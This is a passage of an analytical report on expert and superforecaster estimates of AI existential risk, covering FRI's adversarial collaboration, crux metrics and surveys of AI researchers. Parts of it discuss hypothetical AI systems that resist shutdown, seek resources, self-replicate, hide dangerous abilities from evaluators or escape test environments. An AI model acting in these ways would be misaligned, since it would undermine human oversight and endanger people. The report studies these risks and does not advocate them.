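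| *Concerned:* many things would have to go right for humanity to survive | No |
| *Concerned:* past frequencies are a poor guide to something unprecedented | Yes |
| *Concerned:* progress is fast | Yes |
| *Concerned:* AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and resist shutdown | Yes |
| *Concerned:* alignment is a hard technical problem | Yes |
| *Concerned:* competition makes developers careless | Yes |

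Most of the arguments match, and some participants could also adopt the other side's tone. One skeptic, whom FRI calls Blake, summarised the concerned group's case in the voice of someone fed up with the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

The arguments each group left out of its summary of the other's case are more revealing than those it included. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary post noticed that the skeptics had omitted the first argument on the concerned group's own list, that survival would need many things to go right. That argument concerns the burden of proof, and someone who misses it could repeat the other five accurately without seeing why they lead to a forecast of 20%. The concerned group did not list the skeptics' point about time, although the two groups' forecasts of when AI would become dangerous differ enormously.

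A good summary is weak evidence of understanding, because a student can reproduce an argument for an exam without grasping why it is persuasive. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that deeper understanding may take longer to reach. They did not ask participants whether the other group had understood them, but some volunteered that it had not. Seven of the 11 skeptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied. Six of the 11 concerned participants were satisfied with the skeptics and three were dissatisfied.

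The 2024 report's summary calls the results "moderate" evidence against the idea that disagreement comes from poor engagement or misunderstanding, while its conclusion calls the evidence "strong". "Moderate" is more accurate because all 11 skeptics had already been through the XPT and still put extinction below 1%. FRI's selection therefore excluded any superforecaster who had been persuaded during the tournament's four months of discussion in 2022. The study shows that some able people can spend 80 hours on the subject, question specialists directly and still end with an estimate no higher than 2%. It does not show how a new group of superforecasters would respond to the same treatment.

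### Closer agreement about the next thousand years

The skeptics' median probability that "powerful AI" would exist by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. The question defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. It would count as achieved once more than 60% of a panel of American economists agreed that it had been. This panel was hypothetical, and economists had no other role in the study.

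At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI or by people misusing it, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| Probability of at least one severe harm from AI | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
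| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time up to 3023 | 30% | 40% |

The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40%, more than their overall 30%, because the medians of separate answers need not add up to the overall median. They expected most of the danger after 2100, whereas the concerned group expected nearly all of it before then. In the abstract of the 2025 article, the gap between the groups also narrows over time, with both at 30% to 40% by 2500 and beyond.

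This agreement came from broadening the outcome and extending the deadline. The concerned group's final median for existential catastrophe by 2100 was 167 times the skeptics'. Broadening the outcome to severe harm by the same date reduces the ratio to 4.6, and then extending the deadline to 3023 reduces it to 1.3. Measured as a ratio, most of the narrowing comes from the broader definition. In percentage points, however, the broader definition widens the gap from about 20 points to 27, and the longer deadline then narrows it to 10.

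The groups disagreed most about whether AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100. The concerned group gave this a 12% chance and the skeptics gave it 0.02%, a 600-fold difference. For extinction that AI caused unintentionally, the figures were 3% and 0.01%. The groups were much closer on extinction through human misuse of AI, at 0.5% and 0.03%. The skeptics thought it more likely than the concerned group did that misuse would cause a large drop in well-being, at 4% against 2%.

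Participants also gave the year by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future. The median was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. Three of the 11 skeptics answered "never". Some participants added that this displacement would not necessarily be bad.

To learn why a skeptic would expect powerful AI by 2100 but no displacement until 2450, about 350 years later, FRI read the skeptics' written reasons and held follow-up calls with three of them. The skeptics expected a long tail of important tasks to keep needing people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also expected AI's physical skills, which it would need to control resources in the real world, to lag behind its intellectual skills. They thought AI might run short of useful training data, though two said they would revise their views if AI could learn from sensory data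 as humans do. They also thought people might build powerful AI but decide against using it widely, because of its cost or by agreement. The skeptics gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, and the concerned group gave it 4%.

The groups disagreed just as sharply about economic growth. The concerned group's median probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43%, against 2% for the skeptics. The highest skeptic forecast, 11.2%, was below the lowest concerned forecast, 15%. People on both sides disagreed about how such growth would affect the risk of catastrophe. Ten of the 22 thought it would raise the risk, eight thought it would lower it, and four saw no effect. Those who thought it would lower the risk reasoned that an economy could grow so fast only if people had learned to control very capable systems.

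Many skeptics did not find their own low estimates reassuring. One, using the alias Gus, wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity. The two groups could therefore support some of the same precautions even though their estimates differed widely.

### The dispute over what AI would want

Both groups expected powerful AI this century, so much of their argument was about whether it would acquire goals that gave it a reason to kill everyone. The skeptics thought such goals were possible but saw no reason to expect them over the many harmless alternatives. Blake compared humans to cockroaches, which people kill in their homes but do not hunt down across the Earth. An XPT team had made a similar comparison to raccoons. Other skeptics argued that violence and deception use up resources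 and invite retaliation, so a clever system would usually find an easier way.

Xander, a concerned participant, answered that an AI expanding beyond Earth would be most short of resources at the start, while humans still controlled most of what it needed. This answers the cockroach comparison better than the point about the resources needed to kill humans. Unlike cockroaches, humans would have things the AI wanted, but they could also bargain and fight back. The AI would have to be strong enough that killing them took fewer resources than trading with them.

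Some skeptics expected AI to absorb human values because it learns from human data. Stella, a concerned participant, replied that a system can imitate behaviour without sharing the values behind it, just as a person can predict what an animal will do without thinking as the animal does. A model trained on human data might therefore behave well in familiar situations but quite differently in new ones. Stella also argued that someone would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, and that systems made safe by restricting what they can do might be unable to stop it.

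Stella also supplied one of the better arguments for the skeptics. Most extinction scenarios assume an AI far more capable than every other agent, including other AIs. If progress is gradual, many systems of similar ability will exist at once, and those that benefit from the current order will have reason to defend it. The speed of progress near human level therefore matters a great deal. Concerned participants expected human-level AI to accelerate AI research and pull ahead quickly, while skeptics expected years of testing, deployment and slow adoption before AI went far beyond that level.

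### Precedents and long arguments

The two groups also disagreed about how to reason about the future. The skeptics pointed to the precedent of slow change and added that technologies take longer to spread than people expect. The concerned group pointed to the fate of large mammals after humans arrived. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would disappear within a lifetime, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would remain safe alongside something much smarter than themselves.

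Each precedent has an obvious weakness. Past slow change is a good guide only until a technology breaks the pattern, and the extinction of mammoths is an imperfect comparison because people design AI, while mammoths had no part in designing humans. Only one participant attributed a new forecast to a better understanding of the extinction record, and that participant lowered the forecast, so a closer look at this precedent does not always increase concern.

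Teshi, a concerned participant, described a related difference in how the groups calculate the risk. Skeptics list the things that must happen for humanity to go extinct and multiply their probabilities. Concerned participants do the same for the things that must happen for humanity to *survive*. If each list has five items, each with a 50% chance, the product is about 3%. The first method gives a 3% chance of extinction, while the second gives a 3% chance of survival, or a 97% chance of extinction.

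Both calculations use the same arithmetic, but the answer depends on whether extinction or survival is treated as the outcome that needs explaining. Both are also inaccurate if the steps depend on one another. An AI able to escape human control may well be able to do the other things on the skeptics' list, and a society careful enough to solve one safety problem has a better chance of solving the next. Treating linked steps as independent underestimates the chance of extinction in the first calculation and the chance of survival in the second.

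Rosenberg and colleagues found that the concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments more than the skeptics did. Blake said that when theory meets reality, reality usually wins. The skeptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would raise their estimates. The groups also trusted different people, and each expected to learn more if its own peers changed their minds than if people on the other side did.

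Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's post questioned whether this was a general difference in outlook. One asked whether concerned people also trust long arguments on other subjects. If they do so only about AI, the commenter wrote, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Another suggested that anyone predicting a break with the past has to offer a theory, because there is no precedent. A third agreed but thought this did little to support the concerned side, since long arguments about the future usually turn out wrong and this one had not persuaded people selected for their accuracy.

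That last point would be stronger if the skeptics had earned their track records on similar questions. FRI asked participants only about AI, so the study does not resolve the first commenter's question. The researchers list it as open, along with whether training or personality explains the difference. They noticed that the skeptics met deadlines more often and answered email more fully, and wondered whether they were more conscientious, but did not measure this.

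### Limits on what the forecasts can show

Participants acknowledged that their numbers were rough. Stella called one forecast a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and Gus agreed with Tetlock's original view that long-range forecasts of this kind are very unreliable. The sample was small, and opinions varied so much within each group that the researchers suspect they were measuring many views of AI risk rather than two. The 2025 article leaves open whether the results would hold for other experts, subjects and time frames.

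The researchers had particular doubts about the conditional forecasts, in which participants said how likely catastrophe would be if some other event happened first. They discarded 13 logically inconsistent answers, 2% of the total. Forecasts could also vary greatly with the time spent on a question. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes imagining that AI had killed people in two separate and worsening incidents by 2030, their median probability of existential catastrophe was 37%, compared with 17% when they spent about an hour on a similar question.

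People may also be poor at predicting what would change their minds. Concerned participants often said that particular new AI policies would hardly affect their estimates. Yet during the same two months, several of them lowered their estimates because AI risk had begun to get attention from governments and the public.

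## Which events by 2030 would narrow the disagreement

The participants in the 2023 collaboration disagreed about 2100, but when FRI asked them for cruxes, they named earlier events that would change their minds and whose outcomes would mostly be clear by 2030. If the two groups disagreed about the century mainly because they expected different things from the next seven years, their estimates should converge once they see what happened in those years.

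Participants and researchers suggested about 250 cruxes, and the researchers also considered ideas from separate interviews with AI specialists. Every two weeks, the researchers turned about 11 of the most promising ideas into forecasting questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of the resulting 33 questions, then about an hour on each of four more detailed ones. These four concerned American regulation of AI, two escalating disasters caused by AI, dangerous abilities in AI models, and world economic growth above 15% in a single year. The growth question ran to 2070 and the other three to 2030.

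For every question, each participant gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. The researchers already had each person's overall estimate, so they could work out what that person must believe if the event did *not* happen. With U for existential catastrophe by 2100 and C for the crux, the sum is:

P(U | not C) = [P(U) − P(C) × P(U | C)] / [1 − P(C)]

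### How to measure a crux

An event makes a poor crux if it would change nobody's estimate, or if it would change estimates greatly but will almost certainly not happen. **Value of information** takes account of both. It measures how much one person expects to learn about U from the answer to C. Rosenberg and colleagues build it from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability lies from another:

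D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p* / *q*) + (1 − *p*) log[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *q*)]

If the right probability is *p* and someone believes *q*, D is the amount that person loses on average under logarithmic scoring. Value of information averages D over the two possible answers:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

In the report's example, Alice gives catastrophe a 20% chance and some other event a 35% chance. Alice would raise the catastrophe forecast to 28% if the event happened and lower it to 15.7% if it did not. The value of learning whether the event happens is 0.0045, using base-10 logarithms. Because that number is hard to interpret alone, the researchers divide it by the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will occur. For Alice, that maximum is 0.217, so the question scores 2.1%, about the same as the concerned group's better cruxes.

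The researchers chose a logarithmic measure because many participants' estimates were close to zero. They think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% is often more significant than one from 15% to 18%, although the second change is 30 times as large in percentage points. The logarithmic measure only partly corrects for this, since the second change still counts almost nine times as much as the first. The order reverses only when the results are divided by each person's maximum, which gives 4.9% for the first change and 0.8% for the second.

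**Value of discrimination** applies the same idea to two people. Their disagreement G is the divergence counted in both directions, or what each would gain by switching to the other's view if the other were right:

G(*a*, *b*) = D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*)

The value of discrimination is the disagreement now minus the disagreement they can expect once they know the answer, where *w* is the pair's combined probability that the event will happen:

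VOD = G(now) − [*w* × G(if C) + (1 − *w*) × G(if not C)]

A positive result means that the two should end up closer together, and a negative one that they should end up further apart.

### Blake and Yael

For the strongest converging crux, participants forecast whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective ways to replicate themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

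The researchers paired every skeptic with every concerned participant and ranked the 121 pairs by the share of their disagreement that resolving this question would remove. Blake and Yael were the middle pair.

| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe, current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Existential catastrophe, if evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
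| Existential catastrophe, if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |
| Chance that evaluators find the abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |

The researchers combined the two probabilities in the last row by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds are 0.15 / 0.85 = 0.1765 and Yael's are 0.315 / 0.685 = 0.4599. The square root of their product is 0.2849, which converts to a probability of 0.2849 / 1.2849, or 22.17%.

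The expected gap in percentage points is then 0.2217 × 30.3 + 0.7783 × 19.2, or about 21.7. The question would therefore be expected to narrow the original 22.7-point gap by about one point, or 4.6%. On the logarithmic measure, the pair's expected disagreement falls from 0.4928 to 0.4665, or by 5.35% allowing for rounding. Rosenberg and colleagues give the expected gap as 21.48 points, but they appear to have taken 5.35% off the original 22.7, although that percentage applies to the logarithmic measure and not to the gap between the two forecasts. The error is only a fifth of a point.

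All of the narrowing comes from the case where evaluators do *not* find the abilities. If they find them, Yael's estimate rises by 7.6 points and Blake's by 0.02, so the gap between them widens. The group medians follow a similar pattern. The median skeptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% after such a finding, but gave it only a 1% chance. Most of the expected convergence comes from concerned participants slightly lowering their estimates if several more years pass without the finding.

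Even this modest convergence depends on whose probability is right. If Yael's 31.5% is right, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a consistent forecaster cannot expect to become less worried on average, so Yael has no reason to expect the question to bring the two closer. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. The expected gap narrows under the combined figure because that figure gives some weight to Blake's lower probability.

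Participants also disagreed about what a positive finding would mean. Five concerned participants would have raised their estimates by 5 to 20 points, but Ume, also in the concerned group, would have dropped from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a system able to do all this, and willing to show it to its testers, would probably share human aims, since a dangerous system capable of passing the tests would probably be clever enough to hide its abilities. James, a skeptic, thought that models might only barely pass and that people would respond by strengthening their safeguards.

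### Events that would widen the gap

The table gives group medians for some of the questions that closed by 2030. The last column gives the expected change in the middle pair's disagreement on the logarithmic measure.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: concerned / skeptics | Concerned estimate of catastrophe: if it happens / if not | Skeptics' estimate: if it happens / if not | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
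| Evaluators find AI can replicate, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% | Narrows 5.4% |
| Two major powers at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% | Narrows 2.1% |
| Computing needed for a leading AI result falls 100-fold in a month | 15% / 2% | 32% / 23.1% | 0.3% / 0.1% | Narrows 1.4% |
| XPT superforecasters' median reaches 5% | 30% / 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% | Narrows 0.6% |
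| AI reliably writes 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% / 70% | 25% / 16% | 0.12% / 0.12% | Widens 1.0% |
| AI solves a famous mathematics problem | 10% / 20% | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% | Widens 1.6% |
| US adopts at least four of 12 proposed AI policies | 65% / 15% | 20% / 22.9% | 0.1% / 0.1% | Widens 7.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% | Widens 10.3% |

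For the concerned group, the most informative 2030 question was the one about alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend. The same question was uninformative for the median skeptic, and seven of the nine skeptics who answered it would not have changed their estimates at all. Gus said these researchers seemed to think very differently, so a change in their views would matter only if the reasons for it were convincing.

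The middle pair on this question, Riley and Claire, shows why it widens the disagreement. Riley started at 30% and would fall to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates, or rise to 33.8% if they did not. Claire would stay at 0.0000001% either way. Riley gave the researchers a 20% chance of halving their estimates, and Claire gave them 1%. The combined probability is under 5%, so by far the most likely result is that the researchers don't halve their estimates and Riley becomes more worried. The expected gap grows from 30 percentage points to about 32.9. The report's figure of 33.1 again comes from applying a logarithmic percentage to the gap in points.

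When the skeptic in a pair hardly changes their view, the gap should narrow if the concerned person thinks the alarming answer more likely than the skeptic does, and widen if the skeptic thinks it more likely. For the replication test, the alarming answer is that AI passes, which Yael considered more likely than Blake did. For the proposed policies, the alarming answer for the typical concerned participant was that the government would not adopt them, and skeptics thought that far more likely. Whether the gap is expected to narrow or widen therefore depends heavily on how the groups' forecasts of ordinary politics and technology differ.

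Several popular topics did not work as cruxes. Six questions had no value of information for the median member of either group, including whether the American economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require tests of AI systems before release. Many participants saw no clear link between growth and catastrophe, and did not consider 4% unusual. Poor wording also weakened some questions. Both groups cared whether AI systems with different goals would all tend to seek resources and protect themselves, but four published demonstrations of this would have changed their views little, because participants thought they were easy to produce.

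Each group had 11 people, so small differences in the rankings mean little. When the researchers drew many simulated groups of 11 from the same participants, the concerned group's top few questions kept their ranks, but most of the skeptics' ranking was noise.

### Why skeptics could expect only small changes

These cruxes are weak partly because a consistent forecaster's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If a skeptic at 0.1% sees a chance *x* of moving above 1%, those cases alone contribute at least *x* × 1% to today's estimate, so *x* cannot exceed 10%. No choice of questions could have given such a skeptic an even chance of becoming that worried by 2030.

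One skeptic discovered this limit during the project. Their estimate was 0.000001%, but on a call they guessed that events over the next seven years had about a 50% chance of changing it, almost certainly upwards. They then realised that the estimate might already be too low, and raised it tenfold.

The limit applies to what people expect, so a surprise can still change their minds a great deal. Kim, a skeptic, put the risk at 0.02% but would have raised that to 5% if evaluators had found the three dangerous abilities. This 250-fold increase was consistent with the 0.02% estimate because Kim gave the finding only a one in a thousand chance. The possibility of that finding would account for 0.005 percentage points (5% × 0.001), or a quarter of Kim's current estimate.

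Skeptics' low probabilities for the events also made their cruxes look weak. The researchers recalculated the skeptics' value of information using the concerned group's probabilities for the events, while keeping the skeptics' own reactions to them. The replication question rose from eighth place to second, and its median value increased about 120-fold. The best question for the median skeptic also captured a larger share of what that person could possibly learn, 9.5% compared with 5.3% in the concerned group. These percentages cannot be added up, because the best questions differed from person to person and nobody forecast what would happen if several events occurred together.

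### Mathematics, coding and replication by December 2026

The mathematics question was whether an AI system would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem on David Hilbert's list, or an unsolved Millennium Prize problem. An AI would count as responsible if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judged that people had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting it.

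Two such events occurred in 2026. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about fluid flow. Live Science (September 2026), in "Why would you ruin your career?", reported that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list, followed in November.

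The skeptics had given this a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, but neither group expected it to matter much. The median skeptic's estimate of existential catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it did not. The concerned group's median was slightly lower with a solution than without one, at 20% against 23.75%. The participants' own forecasts therefore imply that one of the most striking achievements on the list should have left the disagreement almost unchanged. However, participants spent only about ten minutes on each forecast, and someone who imagined a single proof in 2023 might react more strongly to two proofs within three months.

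The coding question, whether AI would reliably construct bug-free code of more than 10,000 lines before 2030, is harder to settle. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so length is no longer the obstacle, but "bug-free" is a very strict standard. A similar question on the prediction site Manifold, *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code*, uses a looser standard because nobody could test the original one. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes how Anthropic's model Claude produced machine-checked proofs of security properties in 123 software libraries, but such proofs rule out only the faults they cover. The 10,000-line question is still open on the forecasting site Metaculus, with a 95% chance of a yes, according to the page for a related question, LordNPython's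 *When will a free and public AI be able to write working* (2023).

If the event happened, estimates would again change little. The median skeptic's estimate was 0.12% whether or not it happened. The concerned group's median was 25% if it happened and 16% if it didn't, so its members would have been more reassured if it didn't happen than alarmed if it did.

The replication question stays open until the end of 2030. It resolves yes only if evaluators find all three abilities, so isolated cases of AI agents escaping from test environments are not enough.

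### Searching for better questions

Weak cruxes could mean that the near future reveals little about 2100, or that the researchers had not found the right questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested a more systematic way to find such questions. They interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate and said by how much. Interviewees usually named one event for each of three successive dates, and every event needed at least a 10% chance of happening, given the earlier events in the chain. The resulting diagram branches on whether each event happens, and each path ends in a revised probability of extinction.

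The researchers turned these answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters from the 2023 collaboration spent about a minute on each. The researchers used these quick forecasts and other criteria to choose a smaller set of questions, and the superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each one. For comparison, the superforecasters also forecast ten of the most popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold.

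In the final comparison, nine of the 13 interview questions were more informative than any of the ten popular questions. Among questions closing by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average, a difference that would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time if the two sources were equally good. Among questions closing later, they were eleven times as informative, but that difference was not statistically significant. Harm from AI made up 20% of the topics in the interview questions, compared with 7% on the platforms.

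This is reasonable evidence that asking people for informative questions works better than taking popular ones, but weaker evidence for the ninefold figure. Most of the interview questions had passed a screening that included the same eight people, while the platform questions had been selected only for popularity. All eight also put extinction below 1%, so the comparison measures how informative the questions are to skeptics. The screening worked poorly for the concerned experts. A question that the researchers had picked at random from the bottom half of the list ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions.

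The event that both groups ranked first was AI systems depriving many people in some country of basic freedoms by 2030, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for over a year or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. McCaslin and colleagues caution that one strongly positive opinion accounted for much of its high score. If the event happened, the superforecasters would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 13.4 and the experts would multiply theirs by 1.9. Applying those factors to their average starting points of 0.25% and 16.8% gives about 3.4% and 32%. The experts' figure would then be about ten times the superforecasters' instead of 67 times, but the gap would grow from about 17 percentage points to 29.

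## Surveys of AI researchers, and superforecasters reviewing one argument

The XPT and the 2023 collaboration relied on small groups who had agreed to spend weeks or months on the subject. Surveys reach thousands of AI researchers, including many who have hardly thought about extinction, but each person spends only about 15 minutes on the whole questionnaire.

### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. In October 2023 it tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and offered $50 for taking part. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results alongside those of a 2022 survey with 738 respondents. AI Impacts ran another survey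 in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

The main question was about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" as a result of "future AI advances". In 2023 the median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, a range far wider than the gap between the XPT's medians for experts and superforecasters.

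The AI Impacts question also covers disempowerment and has no deadline, so it should get higher answers than the XPT's question about extinction by 2100. The XPT's AI experts gave a median answer of 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.49% to 10%, so the two results are compatible.

AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. All respondents also estimated how likely "high-level machine intelligence" was to be extremely bad for humanity in the long run, for example by causing extinction. High-level machine intelligence means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most of the figures below come from the preprint of the same paper (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

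| Outcome, 2023 survey | Answers | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22 points | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 51% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out extremely badly | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | – | 38% |

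The version about losing control produced the highest answers of the three. It should have produced the lowest, or at most equalled the first, since losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. The 2022 survey had the same pattern, with medians of 5% and 10%, so this is unlikely to be due to chance. Naming a cause may make the outcome easier to imagine. Some respondents may also have assumed that control would be lost and estimated only how likely extinction would then be.

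The doubling of the median exaggerates the effect, because many people answer this kind of question with a round number such as 5% or 10%. A shift from 47% to 51% in the share of people answering 10% or more was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose by only a fifth.

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Over the same period, the year by which researchers expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2060 to 2047, but their median probability of extinction or disempowerment did not change. These answers may be consistent, because the main question about that risk had no deadline, but they suggest that expecting AI sooner does not automatically make researchers more worried about it.

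These figures are now three years old. In 2023, the respondents collectively gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, but AI solved one within three years. Their estimates of risk may have changed too. Grace and colleagues recount that earlier surveys had also produced varied results. In 2019, 524 machine-learning researchers gave a median probability of 2% to an extremely bad long-run outcome. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war.

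### Who replied, and what they were worried about

The 15% of researchers who replied may have been more worried about AI than those who did not. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, written in 2025 by its leader, Katja Grace, gives several reasons to doubt this. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few people quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Respondents who had thought "little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines are unlikely to have taken part out of concern, and their median was also 5%.

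That last check is persuasive evidence about enthusiasts but is weaker evidence about people who dislike such surveys and ignore them. In 2024, AI Impacts invited non-respondents to explain their decision. Only 12 did, and two cited possible harm from this kind of research as a reason. Some known differences in response rates would have pushed the results in opposite directions. Women replied at about two thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, good or bad. People with a first degree from Asia also replied less often than average, but their median estimate for the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for those educated in North America or Europe.

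Grace acknowledges that the survey cannot separate literal extinction from permanent disempowerment, and that extinction may account for only a small part of the total. Many AI researchers seem to worry more about other things. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which thousands of researchers wrote about their concerns in their own words and mostly named problems other than extinction.

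The AI Impacts respondents had similar priorities. When they rated eleven possible problems over the next thirty years, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. More than half of those asked also thought that people's concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can think that false information is the pressing problem and that the public misunderstands AI, and still give extinction a 5% chance, the median estimate.

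### Familiarity and concern

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested whether AI experts who dismiss catastrophic risk do so because they do not know the arguments for it. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Nobody gave a probability of catastrophe, so there is no median to compare with those from the other surveys.

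| Statement | Agreed | Mean (standard deviation) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.92 (1.13) | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 3.13 (1.19) | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 3.06 (1.07) | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
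| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 2.76 (1.32) | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.39 (1.03) | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

At least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both of the first two statements, since 77% and 43% add up to 120%. They apparently think that catastrophic risks deserve researchers' attention and that others exaggerate them.

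Field also asked respondents how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was the argument about seeking resources and resisting shutdown, listed under its usual name, "instrumental convergence". Only 21% said they knew it at least fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The share who knew an idea at least fairly well was 47% for the alignment problem and 23% for "scalable oversight", which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

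People who knew these ideas tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. Safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, know these terms from their work and are also the most worried, so they alone could produce much of the correlation. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety.

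Field's results suggest that many people accept the ideas without knowing the terms. Half the respondents expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation, and academics and industry staff were only slightly less likely to agree than safety researchers. The groups differed far more over whether people could simply turn such a system off. A researcher who has never heard of instrumental convergence may therefore accept its conclusion and still be confident that people can keep control.

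Reading about the risks had little effect either. Field randomly assigned participants one of four short texts: three warnings about technology and a news article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and people reacted similarly to all four texts. Five minutes of reading is a mild treatment, but the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration barely changed their views after spending a median of 80 hours on the subject.

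In the AI Impacts survey, researchers who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about them. The first group may have thought more about the topic because it already worried them, as Grace and colleagues point out about a similar comparison.

### How wording changes the answers

Wording affected the AI Impacts forecasts of timing even more than those of extinction. Respondents asked when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people gave a 50% chance by 2047. Those asked the same about every *occupation* gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The questions differed in other ways (for example, only the first group was told to assume no major disruption to science), but these differences seem unlikely to explain a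 69-year gap.

The estimates varied even with the form of the answer. Some people gave the number of years until machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better than humans, and their combined answer was 17 years. Others gave the probability that machines could do this by each of several fixed dates, and their combined answer implied 34 years.

The largest effect was in the XPT's survey of the public. The median estimate fell from 2% to one in 30 million, a factor of 600,000, when FRI showed people a list of unlikely events and asked for answers as "1 in X" instead of as a percentage. Because FRI made both changes together, the result does not show how much effect either would have had alone.

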